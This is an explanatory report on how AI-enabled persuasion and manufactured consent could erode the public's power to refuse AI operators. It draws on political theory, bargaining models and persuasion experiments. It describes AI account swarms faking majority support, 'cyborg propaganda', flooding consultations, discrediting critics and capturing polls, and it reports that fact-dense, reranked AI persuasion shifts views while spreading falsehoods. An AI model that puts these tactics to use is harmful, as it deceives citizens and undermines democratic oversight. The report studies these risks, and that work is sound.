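# AI persuasion, manufactured consent and the power of the public to refuse

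## Why would public consent give people power over AI systems and the companies behind them?

Companies and governments that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems need other people to provide customers, engineering work, electricity, land to build on, and laws that let them operate. The people who supply these things can often refuse, and a refusal harms the interests of the company or government. Consent-based leverage is the bargaining power that comes from being able to harm the other side's interests by withholding acceptance. Ordinary people can have this power over AI without owning computers or knowing how to write software.

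People might also lose this power without noticing. If an AI system can persuade them to accept a company's plans, or make it look as if they have, the company may get what it needs without giving anything in return. Judging whether that can happen requires evidence about persuasion, elections and fake campaigns. That evidence is easier to interpret with some knowledge of why people thought public acceptance gave them power, an idea more than four hundred years older than AI.

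In this report, an operator is the company, government or person that runs an AI system and gains from what it does. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with little human direction, such as a program that writes and tests software.

### Legitimacy and consent

Writers often switch between two meanings of "legitimacy". A government or company is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to hold its power, and in the sociological sense if people believe that it does. A dictator with adoring subjects could be legitimate in the sociological sense without having any right to rule.

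The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) links the sociological sense of legitimacy to the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that belief in a social order made people's behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit could. For the normative sense, it discusses the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that nobody comes under political power without their own consent. But Locke also held that a government that suspends natural law (the moral rules he thought bind people before any state exists) is illegitimate even if its subjects consented to it.

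In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies the sociological sense of legitimacy to AI. He separates legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right goals and behave safely. Even if a system behaves well, people may ask who gave its makers the right to decide. His main example is social media. The platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules, and the firms faced the prospect of users leaving and of tighter regulation. The example is better evidence that the firms faced a threat than of how serious the threat was, because it shows only that users might leave.

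Consent differs from both kinds of legitimacy because it consists of things people do. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) divides legitimacy into three parts: power follows established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and the ruled show consent through actions such as voting, signing a contract or swearing an oath. Motive doesn't matter much on this account, because a ruler can point to an oath of allegiance even if the person swore it purely out of self-interest.

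Here, consent means acceptance that people could have refused, shown by voting, buying, working, permitting or obeying. (This is narrower than Beetham's version. He lets each society's conventions settle what counts as consent and does not insist on a choice between alternatives. But acceptance that nobody could have refused gives nobody any leverage.)

The public's leverage over AI companies depends more directly on what people do than on what they believe. A company still earns money from a chatbot subscriber who distrusts it, and even people who admire the company can withhold their support by voting against its data centre. Beliefs still matter because they affect what people will do later.

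Beetham also warns against treating legitimacy as only a matter of belief. He argues that Weber's definition has led social scientists to treat legitimacy as whatever a successful publicity campaign produces. On that view, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor, not because anything was wrong with how they ruled. If Beetham is right, persuading people is harder when their own experience contradicts the message, but the events of 1989 don't show how hard it would be for a far better persuader.

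### Why rulers depend on the people they rule

In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked how a million people could serve one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He argued that a tyrant's spies, soldiers and revenue all come from the people he oppresses. If they stop supporting him, he will fall like a giant statue that has lost its base, so they have no need to attack him.

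La Boétie first explains people's continued obedience to a tyrant by custom, since those born into subjection take it for the natural state of things. Rulers also encourage obedience deliberately. He tells how Cyrus of Persia, after the city of Sardis rebelled, opened taverns, brothels and public games there and never again needed to use force against its people. But the reason he considers most important is the ruler's helpers. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, until a very large number of people have something to lose if he falls. La Boétie, the earliest of these writers on refusal, thus saw that rulers could cultivate the public's acceptance and buy the support of the helpers they needed most.

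Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume made the argument more general in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers, who have only opinion to support them. Hume meant two sorts of opinion: that the government is broadly useful, and that certain people have a right to power or to property.

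Hume argued that even rule by force depends on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. One man's physical strength reaches only a short distance, so people who fear a tyrant mostly fear what others will do on his orders. Beyond that distance, Hume wrote, the tyrant's power rests on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". If people obey partly because they assume everyone else will, then someone who can use AI to fake general agreement may get them to obey.

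Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned the old claim into something closer to a checklist. Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning people's acceptance of the ruler's right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- habits of obedience and shared beliefs
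- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- the ability to punish

All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because police and soldiers have to carry it out. Workers can stop work, officials can ignore instructions, and troops can mutiny or go easy on protesters.

Sharp thinks refusal works only if many people refuse and keep refusing while the ruler punishes them. In his view, they also generally have to act through organisations that the ruler does not control, such as religious groups, towns, parties and occupational groups. Where the public has no such organisations, a united ruling group can deal with its opponents one at a time.

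Brian Martin (1989), a sympathetic critic, thinks in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that this still makes refusal sound too easy. Employees could in principle leave a factory and set up production somewhere else. In practice, someone already owns the other site, the police evict them, and the old company hires replacements. Many people also benefit from a system that exploits them. Technology matters too, because a community that can feed and shelter itself is in a better position to refuse than one that relies on outside supplies. Martin concludes that Sharp's theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor, although he also considers it far more useful to activists than theories built around social structures.

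These objections apply with some force to AI. There is often no obvious oppressor. Many people like the products, and an employee whose firm adopts an AI tool may be unable to refuse it without giving up the job. Operators depend on other people, but this gives any one person very little power. People have more power if they can act together or if they control something the operator can't easily replace.

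### What refusal costs an operator

Sharp wrote about rulers with police and armies. An AI company has neither and cannot tax anyone, so it has to get most of what it needs by agreement.

| Who refuses | What they can do | What the operator loses | How the operator might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters and legislators | Elect candidates who favour restrictions, pass laws | Freedom to sell a product, or protection from lawsuits and taxes | Lobby, or move to another jurisdiction |
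| Residents and local councils | Refuse planning permission for a data centre | The site, and months or years of time | Build somewhere else |
| Customers | Cancel, or buy from a rival | Revenue, and investors' confidence | Sell to employers and governments, whose staff can't easily opt out |
| Staff | Leave, strike, refuse certain projects, report wrongdoing | Scarce skills and inside knowledge | Hire replacements |
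| Officials | Withhold licences, contracts or cooperation | Government sales and legal permission to operate | Go to court, or to the officials' superiors |

These refusals need different numbers of people to work. A council of a dozen people can block a building. A single cancelled subscription costs the operator only a few dollars, so customers have leverage only if a great many leave at around the same time. Senior engineers fall between the two, since there are few of them and they take a long time to replace.

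An AI operator needs consent only from whoever controls what it currently lacks. This lets a small town bargain with a very large company, but it also makes the town an easier target. Anyone who wants to manufacture consent for a data centre only has to convince a dozen councillors to support it, or persuade them that their voters already do.

Some companies act as if public acceptance were worth paying for. Abiri describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions about what the company should allow people to post. He argues that such a board can make Meta's moderation of speech more acceptable but can't justify Meta having that power at all. Perhaps Meta mainly wanted to head off regulation, but even then it would have spent money because it thought somebody might refuse.

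### Reaching an AI agent through people

The public can put pressure on an AI agent mostly through the people who host, power and authorise it. The agent can't lose an election or lose wages in a strike, so refusing to accept the agent itself may achieve little. But it runs on computers and electricity that people provide, and it acts through accounts and permissions that people granted. Those people can switch it off, cut its access or cancel its accounts, and their customers, regulators and neighbours can press them to do so. They are comparable to the helpers La Boétie described, without whom a ruler could do nothing.

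In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) take a different view of where the power lies. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is a claim about what the systems do, and they leave open whether AI is conscious or has moral status. They argue that it is misleading to describe AI systems only as tools, because these systems already screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with very little human involvement.

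Suppose they are right. It doesn't follow that AI agents have escaped the need for cooperation, because a state is an actor too and it still depends on its officials. What changes is the number of people in the chain. If two hundred clerks process loans, there are two hundred people who could refuse an improper instruction. If software replaces them, there may be five administrators. The public can still reach the system through those five, but the chance that one of them will object is smaller, and whoever gives the orders can choose them more carefully. (Replacing workers and soldiers on a large scale would take this much further.)

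### What each side has if talks fail

In bargaining theory, a side's disagreement point is what it is left with if no agreement is reached. Suppose a woman is selling her car to a neighbour, and a dealer has already offered her $4,000 for it. If she and the neighbour can't agree, she will sell to the dealer, so her disagreement point is $4,000 and she has no reason to accept less. The neighbour's disagreement point is to keep taking the bus. If the dealer withdraws the offer, she will probably have to settle for a lower price, although the car hasn't changed. A side usually gets better terms when it has more to fall back on, or when its opponent has less.

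The ability to refuse gives people leverage because it leaves the operator worse off if they can't reach an agreement. A company that can't get permission in one town may have to build in another, a year late and at higher cost. The town can therefore ask for something in exchange, such as limits on water use or a contribution to local services, worth up to roughly what the delay and move would cost the company. If the company has an equally good site in the next county, the town can ask for almost nothing.

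The threat also has to be believable. If the company's managers are sure the council will approve the plan whatever they offer, they have no reason to offer anything.

### The manufacture of consent

The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *Public Opinion*, popularised the phrase "manufacture of consent". He argued that psychological research and modern communications had made this old art a regular part of government, with consequences that nobody yet understood. According to Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, Edward Bernays, who promoted himself as the father of public relations, took up Lippmann's ideas a year later and reversed them. She compared the two men's books passage by passage and found that Bernays quoted Lippmann on why organisations hire press agents but left out the attack that follows, in which Lippmann calls the press agent a censor and propagandist. Jansen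 may be a little too generous to Lippmann, since *Public Opinion* also accepts that leaders in an emergency usually have to secure unity without real consent. Bernays (1928), in *Propaganda*, described the people who manipulate mass opinion as an "invisible government" and an important element in democratic society. His later essay *The Engineering of Consent* starts from a premise Hume would have recognised, that every person or organisation ultimately depends on public approval, and concludes that they must therefore engineer it. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky later used Lippmann's phrase as an accusation in the title of their book *Manufacturing Consent*, which argues that money and power filter the news before it reaches the public, through concentrated ownership and dependence on advertising among other things.

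Manufactured consent here means real or apparent acceptance that those who need it have deliberately produced. It includes both a sincere change of mind after an advertising campaign and letters of support from people who do not exist. The methods used may be fair or unfair.

Suppose a company floods a council with fake letters of support and the council approves its data centre. Most people would say the letters gave the company no right to build, but it still has its permit and no longer has to offer the town anything. If the company instead had to win residents over again every year, at great expense, and sometimes failed, their ability to refuse would limit what it could do, even if its methods were no more honest. Hume thought something like this about the British crown. It could influence an election once in seven years, but no amount of skill or revenue would be enough to win the people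 over for every vote in parliament. His argument rested on the cost of persuasion, which AI may lower.

Whether manufactured consent justifies what an operator does with it is a separate question from whether needing consent still constrains an operator that can manufacture it.

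## How would manufactured consent weaken that power?

A town that opposes a data centre has leverage only if its opposition might stop the project. Let r be the chance that public refusal stops a project. The company has to come to terms with the town if r is 1 and can ignore it if r is 0. Refusal works only if enough people object and the decision-maker learns of their objection, believes it and acts on it. An operator can interfere at any of these steps.

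### Four ways to make refusal fail

The most direct way is to change people's minds. If 55% of residents oppose the data centre and the council follows the majority, a campaign that wins over six residents in every hundred gets the permit. Even if the campaign is honest, the town loses bargaining power, because a company that knows the residents want its building has less reason to offer them anything for it.

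An operator can also fake support. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and vary what they write. Such accounts could post the same view in many separate communities until it looked like the majority view, and some real people would then move towards it. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", which uses real people. An organiser issues an instruction through an app, an AI system writes a different post for each member in that member's usual style, and the members publish the posts from their own accounts. Each member may sincerely agree with the post, but five thousand people will seem to have spoken up independently when one organiser made that decision for them. Officials who count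 those posts will overestimate how strongly people feel, and will be less likely to side with the opponents.

If real opponents do speak up, an operator can try to discredit them. A council will give little weight to residents' letters if it thinks bots wrote them. Schroeder and colleagues expect false accusations of this kind, along with coordinated harassment that drives critics out of public life before anyone can show who organised it. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) found that politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained more support than if they had stayed silent or apologised. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Because the study looked at politicians defending themselves, it is only indirect evidence about companies dismissing their critics. If the same pattern holds for companies, a petition would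 be easier to dismiss than footage of a packed public meeting.

The remaining way is to take control of the bodies that record opinion, such as polling firms, consultation offices and citizens' assemblies. A company that picks the questions for a poll, or supplies the software that summarises public comments, can alter the record without changing anyone's mind. An operator that can't control such a body might try to ruin its reputation instead. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI accounts could spread doubt about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until people accepted a postponed election or a rejected result. They present these harms as conditional, depending partly on whether platforms reward coordinated messages.

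### What a lower r costs the public

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how r turns into concessions. Suppose a company and a town can share benefits worth 100 if they agree on terms for a data centre. If they don't agree, the town has 10. The company has 20 if the town's refusal stops the project and 90 if the project goes ahead anyway. The company doesn't know in advance which will happen, so its disagreement point is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

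20r + 90(1 − r) = 90 − 70r

An agreement therefore gives the two sides a total of 100 − 10 − (90 − 70r) = 70r more than they would have without one. The standard solution to bargaining problems, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, splits this extra amount equally in a simple case like this one. The town gets the 10 it would have without an agreement plus half of 70r, which is 10 + 35r.

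With r at 0.8, the town gets 38 and the company 62. If the company can lower r to 0.3 while the land, electricity and building stay the same, the town gets 20.5 and the company 79.5.

The company gains 17.5 from lowering r, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to lower it. If a campaign of fake letters costs 25, the company does better to bargain honestly. If AI cuts the cost to 2, the company does better to run the campaign, even if it works no better than before. AI could therefore hurt the public just by making persuasion cheaper.

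The example favors the company by assuming that the town has 10 whether or not the project goes ahead. Noise and water use would probably leave the town worse off if the company built without agreeing to any terms. If the town had 0 in that case, its share would be 5 + 40r, which would fall from 37 to 17.

The example also assumes that both sides know r. Suppose instead that the town thinks r is 0.8 and holds out for 38, while the company thinks r is 0.3. The company expects 69 without a deal, so it won't concede more than 31. The talks fail, and if the company is right, it probably builds anyway.

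### What an official can learn from public comments

Officials who want to follow public opinion have to infer it from comments, petitions and protests, which were imperfect evidence long before AI. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who takes a cue from the size of a protest movement, though some extremists join regardless of what they privately know, to sway the decision. A sensible leader allows for this, and would have to make a much larger allowance for AI-written comments.

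A planning official might start out 50% sure that the public opposes a project. She knows that the comments she receives have a 90% chance of being mostly hostile if the public is opposed, and a 20% chance if it is not. When the comments turn out to be mostly hostile, she can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She divides the chance that the public is opposed and the comments are mostly hostile (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) by the total chance of mostly hostile comments (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55). She is now 82% sure that the public is opposed.

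Now suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody has flooded the consultation with generated comments. If so, the comments are equally likely to look hostile or friendly, whatever the public thinks. The chance of hostile comments becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 if the public is opposed and 0.38 if it is not, so her belief rises only to 63%.

She has reasoned correctly from evidence she can't fully trust, and nobody has tricked her. With the same suspicion, she would reach 63% even if every comment were genuine. A company could therefore weaken the residents' comments just by convincing her that flooding is common.

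Capture affects the official differently. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. The bank either follows its official procedure or releases whatever message the country's leader chooses, and the firm can't tell which. Suppose the official relies on a poll in the same way. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the company controls it, in which case it always shows the public in favour. She will refuse the permit only if she is at least 75% sure that the public is opposed.

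| Her source of evidence | Belief that the public is opposed, after a hostile result | The same, after a friendly result | Chance that she refuses if the public really is opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 82% | 11% | 90% |
| 60% chance of flooding | 63% | 35% | 0% |
| 60% chance of capture | 82% | 41% | 36% |

Flooding makes every hostile result weak evidence. Under capture, she seldom sees a hostile result, but any she does see is as convincing as ever, because a company that controlled the poll would never have released it. If her refusal always stops a project, the last column equals r. In the bargaining example, the town's share would then be 41.5 with reliable evidence, 10 with possible flooding and 22.6 with possible capture.

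These figures depend heavily on how sure the official needs to be before she refuses. An official who would refuse at 60% would still act on hostile comments that might be fake. The arithmetic also leaves out that a real official could telephone some residents or hold a meeting. But the official in this example at least suspects that something is wrong. One who fully trusted the captured poll would see a friendly result, conclude that there was only an 11% chance of opposition, and approve the project.

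### How far can anyone move a rational audience?

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a persuader can gain from someone who reasons perfectly and knows the persuader is trying to influence her. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence and convict 30% if the evidence were perfect.

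The prosecutor can do better by choosing what to investigate. His best investigation gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of every hundred defendants, thirty are guilty and seventy are innocent, so thirty of each get a "guilty" result. The judge knows that half of these sixty results are wrong, but she convicts all sixty defendants because each is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

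She does this even though the prosecutor has told no lies and she knows exactly how he designed the investigation. A company could do something similar by commissioning an environmental study that rarely misses good news but often misses bad news. If the councillors were initially 30% sure that a data centre would benefit the town, and needed to be 50% sure to approve it, the study that best served the company would get it approved 60% of the time.

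But the prosecutor has not moved the judge's average belief at all. She ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% is the 30% she started with. Her average belief has to equal her starting belief whatever the prosecutor does, because a rational person who expected the evidence to make her more confident would already be more confident. (The average is over all the results that the investigation might have given. Good evidence can still convince a whole town of something true.)

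This limits what persuasion can achieve. If the judge had thought only 5% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could have won convictions in at most 10% of cases. Requiring more certainty also lowers the limit. A council that started out 30% sure and insisted on being 90% sure would approve the data centre at most a third of the time, however cleverly the company designed its study.

The ceiling rests on three demanding assumptions: both sides start with the same beliefs, the audience knows how the persuader produced the evidence, and the persuader can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the last assumption with cases such as drug trials, which researchers have to register before they enrol anyone. They also show that a persuader who isn't bound in this way can't gain more than one who is, so the ceiling also holds for many kinds of communication that don't meet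 this assumption.

The theorem doesn't hold for an audience that is wrong about where its evidence came from. Officials who mistake five thousand coordinated letters for independent ones will, on average, move in the direction the organiser wants. The theorem therefore describes what a well-informed and careful public could withstand, and is a weaker guide to what AI will do to a real public.

### Why persuasion has been expensive

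A persuader still has to find the right message, and until recently that took a lot of skilled labour. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why the search is difficult. Suppose a persuader wants to select from a collection of true facts to raise a listener's belief in some claim above a certain level. Checking whether a selection works is quick, but finding one that does can be very slow, because each new fact can change the significance of all the others, and thirty facts allow more than a billion selections.

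Computer scientists call problems like this NP-complete. Their solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most experts think no such method exists. Wojtowicz uses this difference between finding and checking to explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many clever people, and why listeners accept arguments they could have put together themselves from public information.

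In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) found that Wojtowicz's proof was wrong because it relied on the case where the listener has to become completely certain. That case is easy to solve. The persuader can report every fact, because if all the facts together don't make the claim certain, no smaller selection will. Grastien gave a new proof that the general problem is hard, so Wojtowicz's main conclusion still holds.

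The result concerns the hardest cases, and many real cases are much easier. In Wojtowicz's example, someone who wants to exaggerate an average only has to report the highest measurements. The listener in this model also accepts the reported facts without wondering what the persuader left out. AI systems face the same mathematical difficulty as people, but they can try far more arguments for the same money. The theorem helps explain why campaigns used to be expensive, but it gives little reason to think they will remain expensive.

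### What those in power might do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs at least half the public to support whichever of two policies it currently prefers, a preference that may change with circumstances. The elite can pay a cost to shift public opinion, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. An evenly divided public is cheaper to turn around when the elite changes its mind about a policy. Suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift in opinion, and 80% of people support a policy the elite has just stopped wanting. Reducing support to 50% takes a thirty-point shift, which costs 225 times as much as the two-point shift needed if support were 52%. As persuasion gets cheaper, the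 elite moves opinion towards an even split faster. The public can still refuse in principle, but the elite can always persuade the few people it needs for a majority.

Competition can change this. If two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly divided public is just as cheap for the rival to sway, so the elite in power may prefer a majority that would cost the rival too much to overturn. If the rival would pay to move opinion by up to fifteen points, 65% support is safe. But if persuasion costs a quarter as much, the rival would pay to move opinion by up to thirty points, and support must reach 80% to be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, once persuasion becomes cheap enough, no majority is safe, and both elites push opinion back towards an even split.

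The model assumes that only the elite in power can persuade, and that people don't resent its campaigns, drift back to their old views or organise campaigns of their own. It also doesn't cover forms of refusal that don't need a majority, such as the resignation of a few engineers whom a company can't replace. It is most relevant to referendums and close elections, and much less relevant to people's other kinds of leverage over operators.

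### What people believe about each other

Most kinds of refusal need many people, so people's willingness to refuse depends on how many others they expect to join them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) builds a theory of revolution on this. Kuran distinguishes what people privately want, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from what they say they want in public. Hiding a private view, which he calls preference falsification, is uncomfortable, but supporting the more popular side brings rewards that grow with the number of supporters. Most people therefore stay quiet until the opposition looks big enough.

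Imagine ten employees who all dislike a project. One will object whatever the others do. Two will object once two others have. Of the remaining seven, the first needs to see three others object, the next four, and so on up to nine. Only the first employee speaks up, and the managers conclude that the staff are content. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. That employee objects, which makes two objectors, so the other one who was waiting for two joins. That makes three, which is enough for the next employee, and so on until all ten have objected.

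An operator could use this in reverse. If fake messages of support convince the second employee that the first is a lone crank, the other nine stay silent because of what Hume called the presumed opinion of others, even though nobody has changed their mind about the project.

But manufactured silence also endangers the operator, because it hides the real level of opposition from everyone. Kuran notes that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure sixteen months before the monarchy ended. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed. An operator that has frightened or fooled its critics into silence may think r is close to zero until the week it jumps to one.

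Kuran assumes that private preferences are fixed, which is reasonable when explaining a sudden revolution but not when people talk to a persuasive AI system every day. His theory also matters most where speaking out is risky. Few residents risk much by opposing a data centre, although employees might if they criticise their own company.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models citizens who must each decide whether to act against a regime without knowing how strong it is. The regime falls if enough of them act. Citizens learn about its strength from media reports, and the regime can secretly pay to make itself look stronger. They are rational and know it may be doing this, but they can't fully correct for it because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and no citizen can see what the others have learned.

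Edmond finds that once information is plentiful enough, more of it helps the regime. Suppose people will resist a company if they think its strength is below 50, and its true strength is 48. If their estimates are widely scattered (with a standard deviation of 20), 54% of them resist, and exaggerating the company's strength by five points reduces this to 44%. If their estimates are precise (with a standard deviation of 2), 84% resist, but the same exaggeration leaves only 7%. When everyone's information is nearly the same, one small distortion moves almost everybody at once. (The people in this example don't correct for the exaggeration at all, so it overstates the effect in Edmond's model.)

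In the same circumstances in which more information helps the regime, more reliable information, from media less willing to go along with the regime's preferred message, makes it more likely to fall. A given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of an equal percentage increase in quantity. On this account, a flood of AI-written news would help the public if it came from sources that operators couldn't influence, but could hurt the public badly if operators controlled the systems that wrote it.

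In Edmond's model, citizens act once, at the same moment, and never talk to each other. He points out that the propaganda would stop working if they could fully pool what they knew. This is another reason to value the independent organisations that Sharp thought resistance needed, since their members can share what they know. It also gives an operator a reason to fill those organisations with AI accounts that pose as members.

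## How persuasive is AI when people agree to talk with it?

An operator that wants to change people's minds can now have an AI system talk to each person separately, ask what they think and answer their objections, instead of sending everyone the same leaflet. Researchers have measured how well this works in several large experiments, most of which follow the same design.

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat by text, usually for five to fifteen minutes, with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated to politics, because people's answers drift a little when they rate a statement twice. If average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among people who talked with the persuading AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the AI produced a shift of 12 points.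 Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a long way, so this doesn't mean that 12 in every hundred people changed sides.

### AI against champion debaters

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as humans on average, according to a 2025 analysis of seven experiments described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported a much harder test, in which AI systems competed against skilled persuaders who stood to earn money by persuading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the work.

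The team ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved listeners, in percentage points, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | What they earned | Their shift | AI's lead |
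| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
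| Elite debaters | 56 competitors, including four world champions | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from one experiment, in which AI did slightly better than its overall average of about 13 points.)

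The debaters had a lot of help. They voted on which issues everyone would argue about, and they earned money for an average of eight hours' research. Their bonus for each conversation rose with how persuasive they were relative to AI. Even so, the best of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments produced an estimated shift of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. (These individual estimates pull each person towards the average for their group, because a couple of dozen conversations are too few to measure one person's skill precisely.)

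Forty-three debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. On average, they moved listeners only 1.0 point more than before, which could easily be chance.

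Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The contest favoured AI in some ways, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. The experiments don't show that an AI system would be more persuasive than a resident arguing against a data centre with a neighbour she has known for twenty years.

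### Why more facts change more minds

An AI system can make more factual claims because it responds faster and at greater length. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their minds.

An earlier and even larger project had pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some subtler methods did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing,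 which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values.

Extra training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A residents' group could run a model of that size on a laptop, but the group would struggle to collect tens of thousands of conversations to train the second model.

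A model's size mattered less than its later training. The team estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information mattered even less. Giving the models a participant's age, politics and stated reasons never added more than one point, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology.

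None of this quite proves that the facts themselves change minds. A restricted AI is also slower and terser, and listeners enjoyed talking to it less. But their ratings of its arguments and how much they had learned fell almost twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. Experiments on voters, described below, provide more direct evidence. Chatbots in those experiments became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

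It is less clear why giving more facts works so well. Each fact might add a little, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes 37 claims may also have a better chance of hitting on the one that matters to a particular listener. If so, an AI that makes many claims doesn't need to search as carefully through the huge number of possible combinations for the right selection of facts, which is the problem Wojtowicz described.

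### When the facts are wrong

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the share fell as persuasiveness rose. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI system with every advantage they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

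David Rand, a social scientist who worked on the project, explained the false claims in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He said a chatbot that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. One of the team's tests supports this explanation, since instructing a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

In the contest with human experts, listeners were bad at noticing when a persuader made false claims. They were about as likely to think their partner had lied when many of the partner's claims were false as when few were.

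Conspiracy theories are a useful test of how much the truth matters, since most of them are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with an AI system that argued either for the theory or against it. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without the usual safeguards gave similar results, so those safeguards weren't stopping anything. (These figures compare people's answers before and after, without a control chat, because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.)

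The new beliefs were easy to reverse. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour before talking to an AI, and 99% sure afterwards. After an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation, the participant was 10% sure. In the first of the team's four experiments, corrections left people on average 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But the corrections came straight after the deception and reached everyone who had been deceived. Opponents of a real campaign would first have to find out which people the AI had talked to and what it had told them.

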